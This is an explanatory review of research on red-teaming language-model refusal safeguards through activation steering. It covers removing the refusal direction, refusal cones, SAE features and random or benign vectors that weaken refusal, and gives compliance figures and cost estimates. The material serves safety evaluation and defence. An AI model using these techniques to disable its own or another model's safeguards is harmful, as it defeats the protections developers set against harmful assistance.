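# Automated search over internal interventions for red-teaming the safeguards of language models

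## What is an internal search, and how does it differ from searching for prompts?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that the people responsible for it can fix the weaknesses this exposes. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations in the 1960s. Developers of large language models now use it to test safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. The most important safeguard here is the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

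Most red-teaming of language models varies only the input text. The tester runs a prompt search, trying many prompts and keeping those that draw out a harmful answer. In an internal search, the tester, usually a program, keeps the request fixed and varies the numbers that the model computes while processing it. The tester tries one change after another and keeps those that make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming method, separates tests of behaviour from "under the hood" evaluation. Internal search has features of both, since the tester changes the model's internal computation but still judges the text it produces.

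### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020). Each layer reads the vectors, computes a result and adds that result back in:

new vector = old vector + the layer's output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After each layer, it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Some components copy information from one token's position to another's, so the vector for "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". Others transform each token's vector separately. After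 the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the vector at one token and one layer. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the residual stream to a shared memory because layers add to it and do not overwrite it. This makes internal search practical, since whatever a tester adds to an activation at a middle layer remains available to every later layer unless one of those layers cancels it.

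A model trained only to predict text does not reliably refuse harmful requests, so developers train it to refuse afterwards. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects requests paired with good replies, including some harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjusts the model's weights (its permanent parameters) until it imitates the replies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result that when refusals make up about 5 percent of the examples, the model often gives safe replies to about 95 percent of toxic prompts. Training with such a small share of refusals seems more likely to change when the model uses its knowledge of harmful subjects than to erase that knowledge.

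A stage of reinforcement learning commonly follows. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI changed the grading for GPT-5. Earlier models were rewarded for refusing when they should. The newer scheme multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, while a cautious, high-level answer can score well. A working safeguard in a model trained this way may therefore produce a cautious answer instead of a refusal.

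The training method also affects the model's internals. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the eight-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-8B in three ways and tested each version on 420 harmful prompts, some of them disguised. The base model's compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that an automated judge ruled it had answered, was 33.3 percent. The rate was 7.4 percent after plain supervised fine-tuning, 4.3 percent after fine-tuning on written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and 3.8 percent after preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

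The last two versions are nearly indistinguishable on that test. Nguyen and colleagues then measured, layer by layer, how far apart the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts lie. Under preference optimisation the gap peaked in layers 22 to 30 and then shrank, whereas under reasoning-based training it grew gradually through the whole network. Two models can refuse about equally often on a given test and still differ in how they do it. (A larger set of 2,000 adversarial prompts did separate the two, at 18.8 percent for preference optimisation and 36.6 for reasoning, so the lesson is partly just that one should use harder prompts.)

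### Changing an activation

Steering means adding a chosen vector to activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the old activation, v is a direction, α is the strength of the change, and h′ is the new activation, which the later layers use. A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction. The weights don't change, so the model returns to normal as soon as the tester stops adding the vector.

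One way to get a direction is to average a model's activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one average from the other. Doing this with harmful and harmless prompts gives the refusal direction, and removing that direction makes the model refuse less. A search needs many candidate directions, but this method gives only one per contrast, and somebody has to think of each contrast first.

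A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a fixed direction, called a feature, and adds up the results. The sum should be close to the original activation. Researchers, or another language model, write a short description of each feature based on the texts on which it is most active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

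A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations have only three numbers and the dictionary holds five features. Feature A, described as "legal language", has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Feature B, "French text", has the direction (0, 0, 1). For the activation (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) the encoder gives A a coefficient of 2, B a coefficient of 0.5, and the other three features zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

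2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 0.5)

To amplify feature A with strength 5, the tester adds five times its direction:

(1.2, 1.6, 0.5) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.2, 5.6, 0.5)

The amount of A in the activation has risen from 2 to 7, and the amount of B has not changed. If the description of A is right, the later layers now receive a vector typical of text far more legalistic than the prompt.

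Real dictionaries can be incomplete and contain many inactive features. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so they may have missed a good deal. Roughly 65 percent of the features in the largest SAE never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also notes that nothing guarantees a complete list of features, and a search that picks from a dictionary cannot test a direction the dictionary lacks.

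A feature's description also doesn't reliably predict what amplifying it will do. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the best one for each of 20 concepts. The best agent's features scored 92.91 out of 100 at distinguishing texts about the concept from other texts, close to the 98.92 scored by features that human experts had chosen. The best agent's features scored 31.47 at pushing the model's output toward the concept, and even the experts' features scored only 57.75. The practical reason to search is that reading the labels is not enough, and someone has to try the feature and look at the output.

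### The two optimisation problems

Both kinds of search maximise a score that comes from a judge, the classifier or language model that reads a response and decides whether it counts as a refusal or as harmful. Write J(q, y) for the judge's score when the model gives response y to the harmful request q, and M(x) for the model's response to prompt x. Prompt search is then the problem:

maximise J(q, M(x)) over prompts x

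where x ranges over all the ways of putting the request. For internal search, let M′ be the model with αv added to its activations. The problem becomes:

maximise the average of J(q, M′(q)) over directions v and strengths α,
subject to: the size of α stays below a limit, and the responses stay coherent

The average covers a set of requests because a change that bypasses the safeguard on a single request is weak evidence about the safeguard as a whole.

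Without the two constraints, the problem would be trivial and its solutions worthless, because a large enough intervention breaks any model. Incoherent output doesn't show that a safeguard is weak, but a careless judge may count it as evidence of weakness because it contains no refusal. The range of usable strengths can be narrow. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that many works have found steering fragile and highly sensitive to strength. Tan and colleagues therefore tuned the strength for each candidate feature on five separate prompts until enough of the output stayed free of degeneration. They also compared each feature with a random direction of the same size, which seems the right control because it separates the effect of the feature from the effect of disturbing the model at all.

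The judge that classifies responses needs as much scrutiny as the strength of the intervention. Nguyen and colleagues used a safety classifier to count harmful answers but counted refusals of harmless prompts by matching typical refusal phrases, and the two methods can disagree about the same response. Chance also affects the results. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, point out that the usual success rate averages the judge's verdicts over many attacks. They repeat each attack several times to measure how often it works.

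There are several kinds of prompt search. Human testers write prompts by hand, drawing on their knowledge of how people misuse these systems. Attacker models, which are language models that write prompts for another model, try far more prompts per hour. Gradient-guided search uses calculations from inside a model to decide which tokens to change, so it needs access to some model's weights, but it produces ordinary input that anyone could type or paste. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, their term for attacks that change a model's activations or weights and not only its input. Steering is the mildest kind of tampering, in that it doesn't change the weights.

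The two searches also cover different kinds of space. Prompts are strings of discrete tokens, while directions vary continuously, though an SAE reduces them to a finite list of features. With 131,072 features, a program could in principle test each one alone at a few strengths, but there are about 8.6 billion pairs. If the search can choose a new feature at every token, testing every combination is infeasible. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, built a system of this kind that learns to select one of about 16,000 features at each step. Its reward on harmful requests appears to favour refusal, so it is trained to strengthen the safeguard rather than red-team it, but the search method is the same.

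### What a clean prompt test leaves open

Suppose a prompt search finds nothing. The worst behaviour among the prompts tried can never exceed the worst behaviour among all possible prompts:

worst case found ≤ true worst case

Further testing can raise the left side, but it cannot show that the two sides are equal unless the tester has tried every possible prompt. Che and colleagues observe that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^100 such strings, and real prompts run much longer than 20 tokens. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) likewise concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on dangerous capabilities but not upper bounds.

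Test results with no harmful replies provide some evidence about a model's failure rate, and Kaur (2026) calculates how much in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model produces harm on one prompt in 1,000 or on one in 2,000. After 520 prompts with no harmful reply, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. Testing is much more informative when failures are common, and 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds that the rate is 1 percent rather than 0.5 percent. However, the calculation treats prompts as independent draws, whereas an attacker searches deliberately for one prompt that works and has little reason to care that such prompts are rare.

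Che and colleagues propose tampering with a model's internals as a complement to searching for prompts. They borrow the reasoning from safety engineering, where builders design structures to bear several times the load expected in use. Their tampering attacks needed less computation than leading prompt attacks, and they report that the success of tampering attacks helps predict the success of prompt attacks.

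Internal search still gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because it samples from a space it cannot exhaust. Its worst case may also be less bad than the worst case for prompts, because a clever prompt might put the model into a state that no single feature reproduces at a permitted strength.

Kaur's analysis also suggests that an internal search that breaks every model it is tried on may reveal a lot about steering but very little about the models. An attack that succeeds 90 percent of the time against both dangerous and acceptable models gives no information about which kind the tester has. If it instead succeeds 90 percent of the time against dangerous models and 10 percent against acceptable ones, a single failed attempt is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as roughly 4,400 clean prompts on an ordinary benchmark for a rare harm.

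### Who can intervene

Steering requires altering activations while the model runs. A developer can always do this, but an outside auditor can do it only if the developer hands over the weights or provides a controlled way to read and change activations. An ordinary text interface provides neither. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release, but they can run an internal search only under the access terms the developer sets.

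Anyone with adequate hardware can search the internals of an open-weight model, because its parameters are available to download. If a closed model's weights leaked, the recipients could do the same. Customers who may fine-tune a closed model through a paid service have more limited access, since they can alter its weights by training but cannot set an activation directly. For some open models, the dictionaries are public too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Developers have not always tested their models against people with this access. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported red-teaming of its openly released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering attacks.

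Most people who use a language model can only type prompts and read the replies, not change the model's internals. Someone who holds the weights can use an internal failure directly as an attack, but for other users the failure is a danger only if some prompt can cause the same behaviour. The value of internal search therefore depends on whether it finds failures that prompt search misses, and whether those failures matter to users who can only type.

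## What do attacks on the refusal direction show?

The best-known internal attack on a safeguard needs very little searching. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction that controls refusal. Removing it from the activations made the model answer many harmful requests it had previously refused, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

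### Finding the direction and removing it

The method, called the difference of means, applies the subtraction of averages described earlier to harmful and harmless requests. Other researchers had already used it to find directions for truth and sentiment. It needs no examples of harmful answers and no gradient calculations. Arditi and colleagues estimated that disabling refusal in a 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than five dollars in computing.

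Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, r = (0.6, 0.8). To remove this direction from an activation h, one computes

h′ = h − (r·h)r

where r·h, the dot product, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. It measures how far h extends along r. For h = (5, 2):

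r·h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6
h′ = (5, 2) − 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.24, −1.68)

The new activation has no component along r, since 0.6 × 2.24 − 0.8 × 1.68 = 0, and its component perpendicular to r is unchanged. This operation projects h onto the line perpendicular to r. In a real model, the perpendicular space has many dimensions instead of one.

Removal by projection subtracts each activation's exact component along the refusal direction. Steering with a negative strength instead subtracts the same amount from every activation, which can be too little or too much. Projection turns both averages above, (4, 5) and (1, 1), into (0.16, −0.12). The average harmful request and the average harmless request now give the next part of the model the same input, although individual requests still differ in other directions.

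### How well the attack worked

On a first set of 100 harmful requests, the unaltered models refused nearly everything, and removing the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals. Arditi and colleagues then compared removal with other attacks, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. For this comparison they removed the direction by permanently editing the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to the original method and matters most for models whose weights are public. The table gives compliance rates in percent. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's text. The last column shows results for a gradient-guided search that optimises a separate prompt for each request.

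| Model | No attack | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | Prompt search, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | not run |

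Removing the refusal direction worked about as well as the prompt search on the two Qwen models where both figures exist. It did clearly worse on Llama 2 with the default system prompt. On the 70B model, it succeeded on only 4.4 percent of requests, compared with 36 percent for the prompt search, so access to a model's internals doesn't automatically give the stronger attack. The comparison is a little unfair to removal, because removal applies the same change to every request and anyone who holds the weights can leave out the system prompt. Arditi and colleagues examined why the system prompt protects Llama 2 but not Qwen, and concluded that its wording alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

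The models kept their general abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Several TruthfulQA categories (conspiracies, stereotypes, misinformation) are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so the drop may have the same cause as the loss of refusal.

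The measurement of refusal was cruder. The 100-request test checked the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and separately ran a safety classifier on them, because either check alone is misleading. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, Llama 3 70B with the direction removed explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful.

### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

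Arditi and colleagues concluded that the refusal direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual definitions: a component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Removing the direction tests necessity, but adding it tests a weaker form of sufficiency because the rest of the model is still running.

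Both results depend on the conditions of the test. With the default system prompt, removing the direction from the 70B Llama 2 model left the safeguard working for about 95 percent of requests, so the direction was hardly necessary in that setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that another component might compensate on different inputs, and that an added direction may bypass the computation that would normally produce it.

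Passing both tests doesn't show that the direction is the whole mechanism of refusal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that an experiment of this kind supports the claim that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the model has no other route to refusal, or that the finding will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a safeguard). The unaltered model may not even use the direction. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites work in which an intervention flipped a model's behaviour through a direction that the unaltered model does not use, and still passed the usual checks for necessity and sufficiency.

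To find out whether someone with the weights can disable the safeguard, it is enough to measure how often the model complies after the refusal direction is removed, whatever that direction represents. Predicting which prompts will get through, or repairing the safeguard, requires knowing much more about how the model normally refuses.

Later tests on other models gave mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed a refusal direction from OLMo-3-7B. Refusals fell from 25 percent to zero, while the model's accuracy in judging right from wrong fell only from 75 to 73 percent. The same operation on Llama 3.1 8B cut that accuracy from 75 to about 60 percent, whereas removing random directions left it almost unchanged. The original 13 models all date from 2024 or earlier, and Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not extend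 to larger or newer models.

### From one direction to a cone

If the difference of means finds a direction that disables refusal, there may be others that it doesn't find. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for them by optimisation. Their search starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent, which means calculating how a small change in each of the direction's numbers would affect an error score and then moving so as to reduce the error. The score has three parts:

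- Removing the direction should make the model answer harmful requests.
- Adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.
- Removing it should leave the answers to harmless requests unchanged.

The third part has no counterpart in the difference of means, which captures whatever separates the two sets of requests, including things unrelated to refusal. Including this part seems to have helped. On Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference-of-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8.3 points, while removing the optimised direction lowered it by 4.4. Averaged over the seven models in that comparison, the drop was 40 percent smaller with the optimised direction. As an attack, the optimised direction was about as effective as the difference-of-means direction when removed, and on average more effective when subtracted.

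Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. A cone in their sense is the set of all combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero (and not all of them zero)

where the b's are perpendicular directions of length one. With two of them, b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) but not (0.6, −0.8). The search found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

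All the directions in a cone are combinations of at most five directions, so their infinite number is not evidence of infinitely many weaknesses. They also vary in effectiveness. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and found that the worst were much less effective in cones with more dimensions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, this decline was faster in the smaller models.

Perpendicular refusal directions don't necessarily act on different parts of the safeguard. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the hand-built one, but removing it still weakened the hand-built direction in later layers, because those layers combine their inputs non-linearly. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. They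 found several refusal directions that approximately met this condition. Each additional direction was less effective than the ones before it, but still clearly better than a random vector.

The best evidence that these directions do different things comes from removing several at once. On Gemma 2 2B, compliance rose with each independent direction removed, and with four or more removed it exceeded the rate for the hand-built direction. Removing several difference-of-means directions taken from different layers did not produce a similar gain. Repeating the same contrast at another layer apparently finds the same weakness, while optimising explicitly for independence finds additional ones.

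Prompts can also change a model's activation along at least some of these directions. Arditi and colleagues found that one nonsense suffix that makes Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress the first of their independent directions. Those suffixes got past refusal 36 percent of the time, roughly the rate they achieved by removing the direction.

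### Harmfulness and refusal are separate

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect and left open what it represents, which might equally be harm or danger. The difference of means cannot settle this because the model refuses the harmful requests in the contrast, so the subtraction mixes harmfulness with refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. They report that the activations for accepted harmful requests were close to those for other harmful requests at the first position, and close to those for other accepted requests at the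 second. The model's activations thus carry information about harm at one position and about whether the model will refuse a few tokens later.

Contrasts at the two places give two directions. The cosine of the angle between them, a standard measure of similarity, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine of only about 0.1 for Llama 2. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar 0.16 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. *HARC* (2026) reports finding both directions in all five model families it covers.

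Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates don't distinguish the two. To distinguish them, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and permitted only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it as "No".

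This shows that the two directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the model's assessment of harm survives refusal steering, because "No" is both the right answer about a cake and a typical way to begin a refusal. On harmful requests, adding the refusal direction turned a correct "Certainly" into "No", which looks like a refusal rather than an assessment. A reply under the accompanying forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, acknowledges that outputs are mixed without the fixed answer format, and that the model may ignore the question and decline. The effect of the harmfulness direction also varies by model. Reblitz-Richardson flipped 33 percent of replies on Qwen 2.5 14B, but on Llama 3.1 8B the rate fell from 23 percent to zero in a stricter version of the experiment with a random direction as the control.

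Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changes the harmfulness signal. *HARC* describes a wider pattern in which jailbreaks suppress one direction or the other, and different classes of attack occupy different regions of the plane that the two directions span. A safeguard can therefore fail in at least two ways. The model may not represent the request as harmful, or it may represent it as harmful and comply anyway. An internal search can distinguish these failures if it records both signals along with the compliance rate, whereas a judge that reads only the output cannot.

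### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons that have little to do with harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, assembled 11 sets of requests from four benchmarks. Some sets concern crime, hate speech or professional advice. Others contain requests that ask for things the model cannot do, treat it as a person, or leave out information it needs. One set contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each set, they computed a difference of means on three models with seven to nine billion parameters.

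The resulting directions were related but distinct. On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular, but adding any one of them had almost the same effect. On a test set where the unsteered model refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless requests, each of the 11 directions raised Gemma's refusal rate to at least 92 percent on both kinds. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One made the model stress that it isn't human, and another made it say tersely that it didn't understand.

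Joad and colleagues describe refusal on this evidence as a single control knob. A possible explanation from their SAE analysis is that a small core of features recurs across all 11 kinds of refusal, with a longer tail of features tied to particular styles or subjects. But they compared the directions at strengths where the models refuse nearly everything, which leaves little room for refusal rates to differ. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which produced refusal rates of only 65 to 70 percent on Llama 3 8B and left the rate on Qwen 7B unchanged at around 50 percent.

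For red-teaming, the more important result concerns removal, and there the directions were far from interchangeable. Joad and colleagues removed each one and counted how many previously refused requests, pooled across the categories, the model no longer refused. On Gemma the figure ranged from 0 to 14 percent, on Llama from 14 to 39, and on Qwen from about 1 to 74. They then built one more direction from requests drawn evenly from all 11 sets. Removing that one reversed 81 percent of refusals on Gemma, 70 on Llama and 87 on Qwen. (One detail is hard to square with the rest: the paper also reports that removing the general safety direction made refusals collapse in several safety categories, yet on the pooled requests the same direction reversed only 2 to 14 percent.)

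It makes sense that adding a refusal direction and removing one have different effects. Many changes to a model's activations can make it refuse, but an attack that stops it from refusing a request must disable every refusal mechanism that the request can trigger. Removing a direction derived from one kind of request may leave the other mechanisms intact.

Differences in style can also mislead a judge. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma 2 9B into components for different categories of request. Removing one component at a late layer changed the replies from first-person refusals to third-person warnings that the request or substance is dangerous. A search that looks for stock refusal phrases would count such a warning as a successful attack.

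### What an automated search has to beat

A hand-built contrast finds one serious weakness in refusal for a few dollars. If an automated search runs thousands of trials and returns an intervention that suppresses refusal, it may only have rediscovered that weakness at greater expense. Its result should be compared with the best hand-built direction available, and the mixed direction of Joad and colleagues is a much stronger baseline than a contrast built from one kind of request.

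The check that needs the least compute is to measure the cosine between the direction a search returns and the refusal direction. With r = (0.6, 0.8) as before, if the search returns v = (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.96. Applying the removal formula to v leaves (0.224, −0.168), which has length only 0.28. If the intervention stops working once the part shared with r is gone, the search has found the refusal direction again. A low cosine is less informative than a high one, because perpendicular directions can still interfere in later layers and distinct directions can draw on the same features.

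It is better to compare which requests the model answers under each intervention. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 harmful requests when the hand-built direction is removed. An intervention found by search that makes it answer 60, 58 of them among those 80, adds almost nothing. If another makes it answer only 25, but 15 of those are outside the 80, the search has found a weakness that the contrast missed, despite the far lower compliance rate.

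Some of those 15 could still be luck, since a model that samples its words at random may answer on one attempt and refuse on the next. To account for this in one experiment, Wollschläger and colleagues tried several directions from a cone on each request and kept the best result, then gave a single direction the same number of randomly varied attempts. Using several directions worked better when there were few attempts, but randomness accounted for most of the success when there were many. The random-direction control that Tan and colleagues used is also relevant, because interventions unrelated to safety can weaken refusal.

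A search's objective can lead it back to what is already known. Wollschläger and colleagues trained their directions to reproduce short example answers, and generated the harmful ones by removing the difference-of-means direction. They list this reliance on a single set of targets as a limitation and say they cannot rule out undiscovered regions that also control refusal. They suggest using reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. The search would then not have to imitate particular answers, but rediscovering the refusal direction would score as highly as finding a new weakness.

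## Do interventions unrelated to safety also weaken refusal?

Researchers build the refusal direction to control refusal, but most people who steer a model have other aims, such as replies in Portuguese, a fixed output format or a warmer tone. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering for such aims leaves refusal intact, with steering in random directions as a control. Both kinds of steering made models answer some harmful requests that they otherwise always refused.

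### Random directions

The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. In the main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 random directions on every request, using models with seven or eight billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 families. A separate language model labelled each response as harmful or safe, and was instructed to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe. People checked 100 of the responses labelled harmful and disagreed with six of the labels. They did not check for harmful responses that had been labelled safe.

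The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reported that random steering raised compliance from zero to between 2 and 27 percent, depending on the model, and that SAE features added a further 2 to 4 points. The version for the 2026 ICLR conference reports 1 to 13 percent for random steering and calls the potential of SAE features "comparable". Gentler steering probably explains much of the drop, since Korznikov and colleagues chose steering strengths for the revised experiments that barely affect a model's general abilities. Llama's accuracy on a standard knowledge test, for example, fell by less than 1 percent.

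Llama 3.1 8B complied with 4.6 percent of requests and Qwen 2.5 7B with 3.8 percent, averaged over all requests and directions. Compliance varied widely by topic. Llama complied with 13 percent of requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1 percent of those about sexual content or economic harm. Compliance also depended on the strength of the steering. In tests on a single request, Llama's rate reached 18 percent under the strongest steering, while Falcon's peaked at 3 percent and then fell as its output became incoherent. Steering in early and middle layers weakened refusal much more than steering in late ones.

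The length of these random vectors was a sizeable fraction of the average length of the activations, so the disturbances were not slight. The experiment could not detect random directions that strengthen refusal, because the compliance rate started at zero and could not fall.

### Features with harmless descriptions

Korznikov and colleagues also tested 1,000 features from an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B. The features produced an average compliance rate of 4.6 percent over the 100 requests, the same as random directions. On the single request, where features and random directions were applied at the same layer and strength, compliance was 1 to 4 points higher with features. The features may also have a small advantage that the larger comparison missed, because it applied them at a somewhat later layer, where steering tends to be less effective.

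Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model answer at least one harmful request, and 353 made it answer at least five (one figure caption still gives 668). Among the random directions, 387 made it answer at least five. The most effective feature made the model answer 35 of the 100 requests.

Of the features, 18 percent never worked and one worked 35 times. If every feature had the same 4.6 percent chance on every request, about 99 percent would work at least once, and hardly any would work more than 15 times. Some features are therefore much more harmful than others, so a search can look for them.

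The features that weakened refusal most had labels with no obvious link to safety, such as "modal auxiliary verbs expressing possibility", "providing a list of options" and "brand identity". Korznikov and colleagues tried the "brand identity" feature through a public steering service with its default settings, and the model complied with several harmful requests, sometimes opening with a disclaimer or presenting the answer as fiction. The labels may also be inaccurate. Random directions, which have no meaning, weakened refusal about as much, so the effect need not have anything to do with modal verbs or brands.

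A natural defence would be a blocklist of dangerous features. A developer could build one without much testing by trying each feature on a few harmful requests and banning those that weaken refusal, but only if a feature that weakens refusal on one request tends to do so on others. Korznikov and colleagues estimated how often a feature that worked on at least one request in one category also worked on a random request from another. The probabilities were low, often close to the rate for features in general. They found only one weak pattern, in which features that worked in the more resistant categories were slightly more likely to work in the easier ones.

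A thorough test would therefore need to try every feature on a very large set of requests. Testing a dictionary of 131,072 features on only 100 requests would take about 13 million responses at a single strength, and a feature that passed might still make the model comply with the next harmful request. Banning every feature that ever made the model comply would also rule out most of the dictionary, since 82 percent of the tested features did so at least once. The ban would not stop anyone who can add an arbitrary vector, because random directions are not in the dictionary.

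Some steering vectors do generalise. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a vector from the changes that training on insecure code makes to a model's activations. Steering with this vector produced harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested.

### Vectors learned from harmless data

Developers who steer a model usually learn a vector for a specific purpose rather than picking a feature at random. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) learned two such vectors from harmless data alone. One makes a model more compliant, and the other makes it answer in JSON. They then gave three open-weight models 400 undisguised harmful requests from HarmBench.

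Both vectors raised compliance with harmful requests on every model. The compliance vector raised it from 2 percent to 38.5 percent on Llama 3 8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0 to 11.5 percent on Llama 2 7B. The benefit to ordinary users could be much smaller, as on Llama 3 8B, where the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2 percent to zero.

The JSON result is better evidence than the compliance result that steering unrelated to safety can weaken refusal, because the way a formatting vector is built has no connection to refusal. Xiong and colleagues built the compliance vector by contrasting refusing and accepting replies to harmless instructions, so it is built much like a refusal direction with the sign reversed. It would be surprising if it did not also weaken refusal of harmful requests.

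Steering also made the models more vulnerable to prompt attacks. One automated attack succeeded on 77 percent of requests against the unsteered Llama 2 7B, 95 percent with the compliance vector and about 89 percent with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often against the steered model, but Xiong and colleagues ran those on only 50 requests, and the JSON vector added two or three successes.

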